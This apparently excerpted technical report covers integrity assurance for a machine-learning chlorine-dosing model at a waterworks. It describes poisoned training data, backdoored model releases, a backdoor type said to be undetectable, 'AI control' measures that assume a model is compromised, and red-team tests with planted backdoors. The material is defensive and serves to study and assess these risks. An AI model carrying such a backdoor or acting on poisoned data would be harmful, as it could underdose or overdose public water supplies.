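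| Find hazards | The ways in which the plant could cause harm | Corrupted data, files and settings as possible causes |
| Set safety requirements | Limits on what the system may do | Rules such as "only an approved release may set the dose" |
| Assign levels | Targets for reliability and security | Which protections still work if the model is corrupt |
| Gather evidence | Tests, inspections and records | Attestation results, the validator's report, times from rollback drills |
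| Argue the safety case | A structured argument that the plant is safe enough | Claims that the data and the release are sound |
| Control later changes | Rules for re-approval | A new manifest, a list of differences and two approvals |

The manifest matters from the first step because it ties the later evidence to one release. A test report on January's release, for example, is not evidence about a server running February's. Bloomfield and Rushby regard configuration management as a minimum for trusting any system, since engineers must know what the system is and what each piece of evidence relates to.

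Engineers also have to review more than the AI component. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), Adelard's report for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), advises reviewers to study the whole system first. At the waterworks, that includes the historian, the remote-access software and the people who approve releases. A review of the model server alone would miss the edits somebody made to the historian in August.

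Engineers often look for hazards with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which they take each signal in turn and ask what would happen if it were late, wrong or absent. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that AI may need extra prompts, such as "is a lie". For integrity, useful additions would be "false but plausible" and "from the wrong release". The first would cover cases such as a false turbidity reading that suits the season, which would not raise suspicion as a reading of zero would.

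Setting the right requirements is harder than meeting them. Bloomfield and Rushby write that accidents of modern aircraft have come from flaws in the safety requirements, or in the hazard analysis and assumptions behind them, and never from a failure to verify the system against those requirements. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers did not deal with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. The dosing model also relies on a single turbidity sensor.

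### From a false turbidity reading to an overdose

Suppose the river is clear and needs 1.2 milligrams of chlorine per litre, but air bubbles in the turbidity sensor make the water look very cloudy, or an intruder falsifies the signal on its way to the server. The model behaves as its developers intended and raises its proposals towards 6 milligrams per litre. Attestation detects no fault because nobody has altered the release. The works considers anything above 5 harmful. The release allows a change of only 0.2 between doses, so without the hard-wired circuit the dose would pass 5 after about 100 minutes, and the water would reach the first customer 40 minutes later. The circuit should stop the rise at 3.

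To assign levels, engineers compare how often a harmful overdose could happen with how often the works can tolerate one. Suppose a false reading this severe occurs once in five years, the circuit fails 1 in every 500 times it has to act, and the works will tolerate one harmful overdose in 10,000 years. For simplicity, the example assumes that the PLC has no checks of its own.

```
tolerable rate  =  rate of false readings × P(model overdoses) × P(limit fails)

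without limit:  0.0001 = 0.2 × P(model)             P(model) = 0.0005,  1 in 2,000
with limit:     0.0001 = 0.2 × P(model) × 0.002     P(model) = 0.25,    1 in 4
```

Without the circuit, the works would rely on the model to prevent overdoses. The model could then turn no more than 1 in 2,000 false readings into a harmful proposal, which falls in the band for safety integrity level (SIL) 3. To support that figure, the validator would need to run about 6,000 trials with false readings without a failure, and repeat them for every monthly release. With the circuit, the works would still meet its target if the model turned one false reading in four into a harmful proposal, a requirement too weak for any SIL.

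The result depends on what the circuit limits. If it caps the pump's speed, it limits milligrams per second, not milligrams per litre. At a flow of 100 litres a second, a cap of 300 milligrams a second allows a dose of up to 3 milligrams per litre. When the flow falls to 40 litres a second at night, the same cap allows 7.5, which is harmful. A cap low enough for the night would allow only 1.2 by day, too little for cold, cloudy water. The circuit therefore needs its own flow meter, which becomes part of the safety function.

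An attacker can also make overdoses more frequent without making the circuit less reliable. The circuit's 1 in 500 chance of failure is an average over the year. If staff test the circuit once a year, a hidden fault lasts six months on average, so this figure implies that the circuit breaks about 0.004 times a year (0.004 × 0.5 = 0.002). Someone who briefly falsifies the reading every night will cause an overdose on the first night after the circuit breaks. That would happen about once in 250 years, 40 times as often as the works can tolerate. The works should investigate every activation of the limit as an incident, because frequent activations are a sign of either a bad sensor or an intruder.

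The circuit does not prevent underdosing. For that hazard, the model would still have to fail no more than 1 time in 2,000 if the other figures were the same. A component must meet the strictest requirement for any of its hazards, so the hard-wired limit alone does not lower the dosing model's level.

### What a safety case loses when its data are doubtful

Engineers bring the evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The best-known method for the learned part of that argument comes from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out six stages, each of which ends with a piece of the argument:

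1. Scoping decides which of the system's safety requirements fall on the model. If conventional equipment provides redundancy, the model's burden can shrink, as it did with the dose limit.
2. Requirements turn those duties into something measurable, such as the largest dose error allowed in cold, cloudy water.
3. Data management specifies, collects and checks three datasets, for development, for the developers' own tests and for verification.
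4. Model learning covers the choice of model, its training and those internal tests.
5. Verification tests the model on data that its developers have not seen, or proves properties of it mathematically.
6. Deployment checks the model inside the real system, including how the system copes with its errors.

The method is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before they go into service, so it suits the dosing model. Engineers repeat the deployment stage for each update.

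Data support several of these stages. Hawkins and colleagues ask engineers to show that data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. The records edited in August would meet the first three criteria because they come from the right sensors, cover every season and contain the usual share of cold, cloudy water. They fail only on accuracy, because their doses are wrong. The table shows how that failure affects the argument.

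| Claim in the safety case | After the August edits |
|---|---|
| The requirements for the data are adequate | Still holds, because it concerns what the data should be like |
| The data meet those requirements | Fails on accuracy |
| The model passes its internal tests | True, but worthless, because the test records contain the same edits |
| Verification was independent of the developers | May be true, but gives no protection if the verifiers took their data from the historian |
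| The model meets its safety requirements in tests | Has support only if the verifiers had their own samples |
| The model has a mathematically proved property | Still holds, because the proof concerns the weights |
| The system copes with the model's errors | Holds for overdosing and fails for underdosing |

One bad dataset therefore removes most of the support for the model without making any document false. Adelard's consultants state as a general rule that any claim based on suspect data is itself suspect. They list data integrity as a separate principle, alongside relevance and completeness. Hawkins and colleagues do not list it separately, although their methods for checking accuracy, such as having experts review a sample, would help. If all 2,100 cold, cloudy records in the year's 105,000 were wrong, a random sample of 100 would have an 87% chance of including at least one. An expert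 would recognise the error only by comparing the record with a laboratory result.

An operator can show this dependence by recording the doubt in the safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby call a recorded doubt a "defeater" and require engineers either to refute each one or to accept it openly as a remaining risk. At the waterworks, one defeater would be that somebody could have edited the verification data. The signed nightly hashes and the validator's own samples are the evidence against it.

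### Why a learned component needs a guard

Bloomfield and Rushby would surround a learned component with conventional guards, because tests alone cannot justify very high confidence in it and nobody understands how it works well enough to provide the rest of that confidence.

A learned model may be extremely reliable, but the argument is about whether engineers can justify that claim before an accident, which is also what a regulator has to judge.

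Bloomfield and Rushby call this the dependability perspective. They contrast it with a "trustworthiness" perspective, whose supporters seek assurance for the model itself through careful training, internal safeguards and testing. They see a spectrum between the two, with engineers differing in how much credit they give the model. That choice affects how much testing the model needs. Suppose the works adds a guard against underdosing that fails 1 time in 100 and has its own turbidity sensor, so that the two do not fail together. The model's permitted failure rate rises from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 20, and the validator needs 59 clean trials instead of about 6,000.

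Guards work best when they need no learned component of their own. For example, if an unmanned aircraft must stay inside a fixed block of airspace, conventional navigation equipment can determine its position and conventional guidance can turn it back. A self-driving car is harder to guard because the guard has to recognise a pedestrian before it can brake. Bloomfield and Rushby recount how an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other, and never predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same perception would not have helped.

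The waterworks is much closer to the aircraft, because ordinary instruments can measure flow, turbidity and chlorine. But a guard can act only on the readings it receives, so an intruder who falsifies the readings from both turbidity sensors defeats the guard and the model together. Guards therefore make the works less dependent on the model but more dependent on a few instruments.

A drawback of crude guards is that they may intervene when nothing is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby note that designers then have to make the main system behave more cautiously to avoid triggering the guard. Operators would learn to ignore a dosing guard that trips every week.

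### The case from aviation for trusting the component itself

Aviation engineers have made the best case for giving a learned component more credit. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term "learning assurance" for systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the data and training, and that the model performs acceptably on inputs it has not seen. Regulators already accept conventional flight software on the basis of strict methods, so supporters argue that equally strict methods for data and training should earn a model some credit.

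For small models, developers can go beyond good methods and prove some properties of the model's behaviour. Hawkins and colleagues cite a neural-network version of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to steer away from a collision. Researchers used automated mathematical solvers to prove that the regions in which the network gives an alert are uniform and contain no inconsistent alerts. Bloomfield and Rushby say that this kind of knowledge, which covers behaviour in every case, is missing for learned components in general. Like the dosing model, the ACAS Xu network takes only a handful of numbers as input.

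Confidence in a component can also be quantified. In *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023) do this with Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that gives an estimate together with its uncertainty. They want regulators to use the figures when approving a component, and the system to use them in operation to switch to a backup when confidence falls. Their earlier paper, *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020), applies the idea to a whole system, an unmanned aircraft that taxis with the help of a neural network.

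This case shows that learned components can earn credit. A proof that the dose never falls below 1.4 milligrams per litre in cold, cloudy water would be better evidence than 6,000 trials, and the works could run it again for each release. The case is less convincing as a reason to leave out the guard, because the proof covers only the property that engineers thought to state and assumes the sensor readings are correct. Switching to a backup when confidence falls is also a kind of guard.

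Quantified confidence is also vulnerable to poisoning. The estimate comes from data, so an attacker who edits every cold, cloudy record in the same direction supplies many consistent examples. The method could then report high confidence in the doses that are wrong. Anyone who gives a learned component more credit needs better evidence of data integrity, because less equipment is left to protect against the model's errors if the data are bad.

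### Security patches and slow re-approval

A safety review assumes that the system stays as engineers approved it, while security staff want to change it as soon as somebody finds a flaw. Suppose researchers publish a flaw in the library that loads the dosing model, and full re-approval takes two weeks. The plant can leave the server exposed for those two weeks, patch it immediately and run a release that nobody has validated, or switch to the fallback until the validator has finished. The fallback is the best choice if the plant can run that long without its model.

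Learned models make re-approval slower. Adelard's consultants explain that after a small repair to conventional software, engineers can usually show fairly easily that unrelated functions still work. But changing a model's data or training can unpredictably alter its behaviour anywhere, so engineers have to repeat many more of the tests and perhaps the hazard analysis. The consultants consider models that keep learning in service so hard to justify that they limit such models to uses where any behaviour would be tolerable.

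Medical regulators have a remedy for part of this problem. Since 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device, and the FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, test and release them, and their likely benefits and risks. If it follows the plan, it can make those changes without a new application. Any other significant change still requires one.

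No such scheme exists specifically for waterworks, but an operator could write a similar plan into its safety case. The limits below are illustrative.

| Change | Limit approved in advance | Test before loading | If the test fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security patch to a library, with the same weights | No dose moves by more than 0.001 mg/L | Run old and new versions on 6.25 million combinations of readings | Use the fallback until a full review |
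| Monthly retraining with the same script and sensors | No dose moves by more than 0.1 mg/L from the last fully reviewed release | Data checks, laboratory cases and a shadow trial | Keep the previous release |
| New sensor or new source of water | None | Full review | Keep the model out of control |

The first row resolves most of the conflict. A patch that leaves the weights alone should not change any dose, and a computer can compare the doses in minutes, so the works could install the patch on the day it appears. The comparison does not show that the patch is genuine, because a malicious update could leave every dose unchanged and still give an intruder access to the server. The works therefore still has to check the supplier's signature and try the patch on one machine first.

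For retraining, a plan agreed in advance saves less time, because most of the delay comes from the tests. An attacker can also learn from the plan which changes will not get a full review. Two people should therefore have to approve any change to the plan.

### What authorities ask for now

The most complete official advice for operators is the voluntary guidance that CISA and its partners published in December 2025. It sets out four principles: understand AI, consider whether the plant needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. Oil, networking and security companies contributed, including BP, Cisco and Fortinet.

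Several recommendations belong in a safety review. Operators should list their AI components and everything that depends on them, and update their existing safety and incident procedures to cover the new ways AI can fail. They should also set thresholds at which the plant returns to a non-AI system. The agencies leave the threshold values to each operator. For example, the waterworks might switch to its fallback whenever the chlorine left in the water differs from the model's forecast by more than 0.1 milligrams per litre on three readings in a row.

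The agencies' firmest warning concerns language models, which can invent plausible but false information. They write that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Under this advice, a language model could summarise the night's alarms but should not choose a dose. The distinction is less clear in practice, because an operator may make a safety decision based on the summary. Adelard's consultants warn that operators notice omissions less easily than errors.

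CISA and its partners also advise operators to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop. With 288 proposals a day, the works cannot follow this literally. As a practical alternative for AI that updates control logic, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds or other sensors to decide when a person must step in. They do not say how much evidence a model needs before it may act between those interventions, and they define no assurance levels.

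The UK's nuclear regulator, ONR, is further along in grading uses of AI, though not in setting rules. Adelard's consultants sort systems by autonomy into those that inform, those that advise, those with limited control, such as over the flow through one pipe, and those with full autonomy. The dosing model would count as limited control. The consultants recommend developing assurance methods for the grades up to limited control before attempting full autonomy. They also say an AI component can be justified if its failures are harmless, if other components prevent the harm, or if it removes greater risks than it adds. The waterworks relies on other components to prevent harm from overdosing. Adelard's recommendations are proposals to ONR and do not change what a nuclear site must do.

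Aviation authorities are moving from concepts to rules for AI. EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI trustworthiness for comment in November 2025, after several years of guidance papers on learning assurance. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap separates models that stay fixed after training from models that keep learning in service. Both agencies are starting with the simpler cases.

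The European Union's AI Act comes closest to making integrity a legal requirement. Under Article 15, the provider of a high-risk system must make it suitably accurate, robust and secure against attack. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The high-risk list covers safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and in road traffic. A plant that trains a model for its own use can be the provider. It is debatable whether a dosing model is a "safety component". Its failure could endanger health, which fits the definition adopted in 2024, but a recital says such components protect infrastructure without being necessary for it to run.

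These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the high-risk list and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They were delayed partly because European standards bodies had not finished the standards that would explain what "appropriate" protection means. The Act also allows changes to be approved in advance. If a system keeps learning, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not require another assessment.

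International standards for AI in safety functions are also incomplete. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, classifies uses of AI by their relation to a safety function. The dosing model fits well in its category for AI that is not part of a safety function but can affect it, for example by making it act more often. An attacker who triggers the dose limit every night would exploit that connection. A technical report contains no requirements, so an operator cannot claim to comply with it. ISO and IEC have been developing TS 22440 to supply the requirements on which the draft third edition of IEC 61508 relies. Until that edition appears, a works that wants a SIL for a safety function containing a learned model has to agree the evidence with its assessor case by case.

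## The controls combined into levels

When operators and assessors agree case by case on what evidence is needed, they have no common way to describe the result. For example, one waterworks may check its files every day but never rehearse a rollback, while another may rehearse one every quarter but let any engineer install a release alone. A shared scale would let suppliers, buyers and regulators compare the two waterworks.

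Banerjee and Aarne proposed three integrity levels for developers of the most advanced models, to help fill the gap in existing frameworks. They took the types of attacker they considered from the top three levels of RAND's scale for protecting model weights from theft.

| Proposed integrity level | Attacker to withstand | Attacker's resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (RAND level 3) | Criminal syndicates, insiders, well-funded terrorist groups | About 10 experienced people and up to $1 million |
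| 2 (RAND level 4) | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | About 100 people for a year and up to $10 million |
| 3 (RAND level 5) | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people for several years and nearly $1 billion |

Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to publish these levels in a voluntary standard, starting with the lowest, because defences against the stronger attackers need more research. They list topics for the standard, such as data provenance, approval by more than one person, and checks that the running weights match the approved ones. They do not assign controls to levels, so an operator can't yet use the proposal to decide what to install. The lowest level also starts too high for a waterworks, where the wrong weights can end up running without anyone spending a million dollars. For example, a restart can load outdated weights, or an engineer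 can copy her own file to the server.

### Scores and profiles that come near

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) grades individual controls in more detail. It defines scores from 0 to 3 for 62 security controls, four of which directly concern integrity.

| Control | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes of released models | None | Hashes only | Signed hashes | Signed hashes, with provenance in a registry |
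| Origin of the model | Untracked | Stated | Documented | Cryptographically signed |
| Backdoor test | None | Occasional | Scheduled | Part of the automatic checks before release |
| Rollback | None | Manual | Partly automatic | Automatic and tested |

An assessor scores only what they can inspect, such as a file of checksums, and missing evidence scores 0. Software then combines the scores to rate how feasible each known attack technique is, using a catalogue of attacks and defences called MITRE ATLAS. For each defence, some controls are mandatory and others can replace one another:

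```
strength = min( weakest mandatory control, strongest alternative control )
```

If a defence needs both signed hashes and access control, a plant that scores 2 on the first and 0 on the second scores 0 for that defence. Huang and colleagues used an automated solver to prove that a better control score never makes an attack rate as easier. The proof rules out one kind of mistake in the rules, but it isn't evidence that the ratings match what attackers can do.

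They tried the method on five open-source AI projects, none of them a critical system. They scored only 15 of the 62 controls, because a public code repository contains little evidence about things like supplier checks or incident exercises. The waterworks would also have to adapt some of the controls, such as the scan for poisoned training data, which is meant for vision models, and the backdoor test, which is meant for language models.

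An older framework, *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020), grades rollback more simply, with three levels of control over changes to a model. At the lowest level, a new model replaces the old one. At the middle level, the organisation stores older models but has no formal way to return to them. At the highest level, it has a formal process for changes. An organisation could reach the highest level with an untested written procedure, whereas Huang and colleagues reserve their top score for a tested rollback.

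Breier and colleagues add up weighted scores, so strong controls can hide a missing one. A plant that weights four controls equally, fully implements three and has no rollback at all would still score 0.75 out of 1. They mention that an organisation can set a minimum for each control, which would expose the gap, but they make this optional.

NIST's work is broader and less specific about integrity. Its preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. A profile helps organisations plan which security outcomes to put first, but those priorities do not define how much evidence a dosing model needs.

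The comment period ended on 30 January 2026, and NIST planned to release a fuller public draft later in the year. NIST was reviewing the comments, according to its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*. The profile for critical infrastructure that Sheh and Stanley outlined for NIST is at an earlier stage. Megas and colleagues also mention a series of overlays to help organisations choose the most important controls for AI from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. The overlays could be more useful to a plant than either profile, since the catalogue already contains dual authorisation.

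### Four illustrative levels

The four levels below are an illustration and do not come from any standard. Each level includes the requirements of all lower levels. A release reaches a level only if it meets its requirements in all four columns.

| Level | Attestation | Independent validation | Authorisation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Numbered releases and a daily hash check | None; the builders keep a record of their own tests | One named approver | An offline backup of an earlier release |
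| 2 | A signature over the whole release | Somebody outside the team repeats the tests | One approver, who did not build the release | One rehearsed rollback |
| 3 | Signed records of the training | A separate department tests the release on its own samples | Software requires two approvers for every release | Timed drills every quarter |
| 4 | Repeated evidence from the running server | An outside organisation also searches for a backdoor | Two approvers for changes to training data and keys as well | Proven operation without the model for as long as retraining and validation take |

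Published work supports each type of control, though not its place on this scale.

- For level 1, Breier and colleagues grade both backups and the storage of older models. Banerjee and Aarne recommend comparing the running model with approved hashes at intervals.
- For level 2, CoSAI recommends the signed manifest. The outside validator fits Kim and colleagues' definition of a third party, and the SANS Institute recommends testing recovery plans.
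- For level 3, Spoczynski and colleagues describe signed training records. The separate department comes from IEC 61508, and dual authorisation comes from NIST's catalogue. SANS recommends at least one test a year, so the quarterly timetable is stricter.
- For level 4, Spina and colleagues describe repeated attestation, and IEC 61508 provides the model for an outside organisation. Banerjee and Aarne recommend backdoor searches that use the weights, and approval by several people for changes to datasets. NIST lets organisations choose further actions for dual authorisation, which can include changes to keys. CISA and its partners advise operators to keep a way to run without AI.

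Level 1 mainly addresses accidents. A daily hash check would reveal that the server had loaded January's weights in July, or that an engineer had replaced a file on Friday evening. Level 2 also protects against an intruder who can change the files and the list of hashes but lacks the signing key. At level 3, a single insider cannot install a release, and the separate department's laboratory samples should expose the winter records that somebody edited in August. Level 4 also protects against an intruder who controls the model server's operating system, improves the chance of finding hidden behaviour, and provides a way to get through weeks without a trustworthy release.

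The order of the controls is partly a matter of judgement. A plant with few releases could reasonably adopt dual authorisation at level 2. A plant whose operators worry more about accidents than intruders might rehearse a rollback before buying signing equipment. These differences are harmless within one company, but two companies can compare their levels only if they use the same table.

Any plant where the model can change a dose needs a fallback from the first day, even below level 4. Level 4 also requires proof that the fallback can last for the two weeks that retraining and validation take.

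### One model in three roles

The level a model needs depends on how much harm a corrupt release could do before something else stopped it. An operator can therefore lower the required level by giving the model less authority. Banerjee and Aarne call the general approach "AI control". Operators who use it assume that a model may be compromised and limit what it can do, for example by monitoring its outputs, isolating it or restricting it to narrow tasks.

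Suppose a poisoned release of the waterworks' model proposes 1.2 milligrams of chlorine per litre for cold, cloudy water that needs 1.5. The table shows suggested levels for the same model in three roles, with and without an independent safeguard for two of them. These levels are a starting point, and the hazard analysis may call for more.

| Role of the model | Effect of the poisoned release | Suggested level |
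|---|---|---|
| Adviser | A wrong figure appears on a screen | 1 |
| Proposer; the operator also sees the dose from the chemists' table | The operator can notice that 1.2 is well below 1.6 | 2 |
| Proposer; the operator sees only the model's figure | The operator may approve a dose that looks normal | 3 |
| Automatic controller with an independent guard against underdosing | The guard rejects 1.2, and conventional dosing takes over | 3 |
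| Automatic controller without that guard | The pump underdoses until a probe or laboratory sample reveals it | 4 |

When the model is used as an adviser, it has no connection to the PLC, which takes its doses from the chemists' table. Staff can ignore the model's figure, and Level 1 is enough as long as they actually make their own decisions. If they change the table every winter to match the model, the model is in effect setting the dose, and the works should treat it as a proposer without an independent check.

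As a proposer, the model needs an operator's approval for each new dose. Nobody could give 288 proposals a day proper attention, so suppose the software asks only when the model wants to move the dose by more than 0.1 milligrams per litre, about 12 times a day. In the hospital comparison, the second nurse caught about 29% of errors. An operator who did no better would approve eight or nine of the 12 bad proposals on a cold, cloudy day. Checking drugs is different work from checking doses, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it is still a reason not to treat human approval as complete protection.

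The operator decides better if the screen includes evidence that does not come from the model. An operator who sees the model's 1.2 beside the chemists' 1.6 has a reason to call the laboratory. Without the chemists' figure, she can check the model only against the sensor readings and her memory of last winter. The works could make the comparison more useful by hiding the model's figure until she has entered the dose she expects.

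When the model acts as an automatic controller, it sends a new setpoint to the PLC every five minutes. The hard-wired circuit does not stop underdosing, so a works without another guard should aim for level 4. If the PLC has a guard with its own turbidity sensor, level 3 is more reasonable. The works should build this guard before paying for level 4, because it protects customers from training mistakes as well as attacks.

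### When a supplier withholds the training data

Suppose the works buys its dosing model instead of training one, and wants to use it as an automatic controller without a guard against underdosing, so it asks for level 4. The supplier hands over the weights, code and settings but refuses to release the training data, which it considers a trade secret.

| Evidence for level 4 | Can the works obtain it? | Highest level reached |
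|---|---|---|
| Signed release, training records and reports from the running server | Yes; the records can contain the dataset's hash without revealing its contents | Attestation: 4 |
| Outside tests on independent samples, with a full backdoor search | In part; the validator cannot inspect the records or retrain without suspicious ones | Validation: 3 |
| Two approvers for every change to training data and keys | In part; for the data, the works has only the supplier's word | Authorisation: 3 |
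| Earlier releases, and proof that the plant can run without the model | Yes | Recovery: 4 |

The purchased model reaches level 3. The missing training data weakens the backdoor search most, because the validator can't look for records that might have taught the model a trigger. The successful teams in the Anthropic exercise had access to the training data for the model they examined, and Banerjee and Aarne note that such access usually helps auditors.

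They also want data suppliers to have credible ways to assure buyers of the data's integrity, such as records of everyone who handled it or cryptographic guarantees of its origin. They think this needs further research, so a buyer can't yet ask for a certificate. The dataset's hash would at least show whether the release came from a dataset that the supplier later found to be poisoned.

Because the model has only four inputs, searching every combination of readings can partly make up for the missing data. An inspection at the supplier's premises would also help if it covered the supplier's approval records. If the supplier refuses, the works should add a guard against underdosing or use the model only to make proposals.

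### Why the weakest control sets the level

The purchased model's four scores average 3.5, but its level is its lowest score, 3. Strong attestation cannot make up for weak validation, because a poisoned release can carry valid signatures. An attacker has no reason to try the best-protected route when an easier one leads to the same dose.

The same reasoning applies to equipment. The works might protect its model server to level 4 but let anyone on the business network edit the records the next release depends on. Assessors should therefore examine every system that can change a release, including the historian, the training server and the computers approvers use for signing.

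Huang and colleagues calculated what would happen if a project improved many controls but left others alone. When they raised up to eight controls to the top score in each of the five projects, the total rating for attack feasibility fell by 7% to 18%. In every project, however, at least one attack technique kept the highest possible feasibility rating because a control essential against it was still missing.

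Huang and colleagues also found that a weakest-link rule can be too strict. When they treated every relevant control as mandatory, all 54 techniques received the highest feasibility rating in all five projects, both before and after the improvements. On such a scale, replacing unsigned files with signed ones would not improve an operator's rating. To detect this problem, they suggest trying the rules on a few representative projects and reconsidering them if more than 90% of techniques receive the highest rating in most projects.

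The illustration reduces this problem by taking the lowest score from only four columns. It can also allow alternatives within a column. For example, if a model is small enough, a search of every combination of readings might replace part of the training-data inspection. The people who write the scale should decide in advance which alternatives count, because a supplier would otherwise be tempted to choose whichever it already has.

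Operators should report the four separate scores as well as the level. An operator that reports "Level 2: attestation 4, validation 2, authorisation 3, recovery 3" can see that a better validator would raise its level, but another attestation product would not.

### Objections to levels

A numbered scale can look more exact than the judgements behind it. In the study by Huang and colleagues, two assessors independently scored 15 controls in each of two projects. They gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases and differed by one step in 11 of the other 12. They agreed about rollback in both projects but disagreed in both about whether the project published hashes, one of the simplest integrity controls.

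If assessors agreed 60% of the time on each of the illustration's four columns, and their disagreements were independent, they would agree on all four only 13% of the time:

```
0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13
```

They would agree on the lowest score more often than that, but a works near a boundary could still gain or lose a level by changing its assessor.

Clearer requirements would reduce the disagreement. Huang and colleagues found that it was concentrated where documents described a practice but no inspectable file showed that the project enforced it, and they gave the lower score in doubtful cases. An assessor at the waterworks could also watch the loader reject a release that has only one signature, and two assessors who both saw this would be unlikely to disagree about it. Even when assessors agree, the numbers only rank the levels, so level 4 does not mean twice as safe as level 2.

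Box-ticking is harder to prevent. Huang and colleagues copied two projects and added two automated processes to each copy, one that lists software components and one that scans code for flaws. In one project, the score for scanning rose from 0 to 3. This shows, as they say, that the method responds to real engineering changes, but the score depended on the scan being set up, and a project could get the same score if its staff later dismissed every warning. The effect on the final ratings was small, with one of the 54 techniques in each project moving down one step.

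A works could tick the boxes in the illustration too, with a second approver who signs without reading and a drill that everyone has known about for a month. Each level should therefore include at least one test in which the control faces a real fault:

- At level 1, the assessor changes one byte in a copy of the release and checks that the daily comparison reports it.
- At level 2, the assessor presents a release signed with the wrong key, and staff restore an earlier release on a spare server.
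- At level 3, the separate department receives a poisoned release among genuine ones, and a drill begins at night without warning.
- At level 4, the outside organisation looks for a backdoor that somebody has planted, and the plant runs for two weeks without its model.

Deliberately corrupted releases must stay on test computers. A facility that passes these tests could still fail against an attack nobody planned for, but passing is better evidence of its security than signed forms.

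Banerjee and Aarne propose a larger version of such tests for AI developers. Government teams would try to break into the infrastructure, while specialist companies would try to corrupt models on separate test systems. The companies would begin with full access and knowledge of the defences, then receive less in each round. The results would show how much protection is needed to stop each kind of attacker, which would help in setting the levels of a scale. A precedent in infrastructure security is Eligible Receiver, a 1997 US exercise that used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on critical infrastructure and military networks and found the defences inadequate.

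Cost is a more serious objection for a small works. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of the measures they recommend slow people down, and that this discourages companies from adopting them. Breier and colleagues assume that costs rise steeply as a control approaches full implementation. If S is the implementation score from 0 to 1, they use:

```
cost = ½ × ( (2S − 1)³ + 1 ) × cost of full implementation
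```

A control with a score of 0.8 costs about 61% of the full amount, and raising the score from 0.8 to 1 accounts for the other 39%. The curve is assumed rather than measured, but it fits the illustration reasonably well. A hash check needs a short program, while level 3 needs a department, which a plant with three engineers does not have.

Small operators do have some advantages. Banerjee and Aarne warn that recording every training step would create a major storage problem for the largest models. But if the dosing model takes up 10 megabytes and trains in 1,000 steps, saving its weights at every step would take only 10 gigabytes. Several utilities could also share a validator, which would count as an outside organisation for each of them.

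Banerjee and Aarne limit their proposals to the most advanced models, partly to spare smaller developers unnecessary costs. Model size is a sensible limit for their purpose but a poor one for a plant, because even a formula with five numbers can underdose a town's water. A plant that cannot afford the level required for automatic control should give the model a smaller role. Lowering the required level because a company is small would give its customers less protection than a larger company's customers have.

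The protection a level provides can also weaken as attacks improve, so a level that withstands a team with $1 million today may not withstand one with the same budget in three years. Banerjee and Aarne describe a recent technique, the inductive backdoor, in which a language model learns both a trigger and the harmful response by generalising from other examples. Neither has to appear in the training data, so a validator who searches the records for them would find nothing. They know of no method for detecting such backdoors. They also expect AI tools to give moderately skilled attackers abilities that once required the resources of a state.

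A scale can allow for this if every level has a date. Huang and colleagues fix the version of the attack catalogue, the scoring rules and the project files for each assessment, and put a hash of the rules in the report. When the rules change, they recalculate the ratings. The waterworks could hold "level 3, 2026 edition" for one year, or until somebody publishes an attack that defeats one of the required controls. It might then lose a level even though nothing at the plant had changed. A manager may find that hard to explain to the board, but the old certificate would no longer be good evidence.

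Level 4 does not permit the use of a model in a safety function, and assuming that it does would be the most dangerous misunderstanding of the levels. Suppose honest engineers train a dosing model on clean data, an outside organisation finds no backdoor, and every other control meets level 4. The model could still set a dangerous dose in 1 in 100 unusual situations because it learned the relationship between turbidity and chlorine imperfectly. The works would have excellent evidence that it was running the approved model, but the model would be far too unreliable to replace the hard-wired dose limit.

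Huang and colleagues treat safety and security as separate kinds of risk that need different assessments, and their scores cover only security. A certificate for the illustrative levels should likewise name the model's permitted role and state that it supports no claim to a safety integrity level. The illustrative levels and safety integrity levels both run from 1 to 4, so people could confuse them in a busy control room. A real standard based on the illustrative levels would do better to use the letters A to D.
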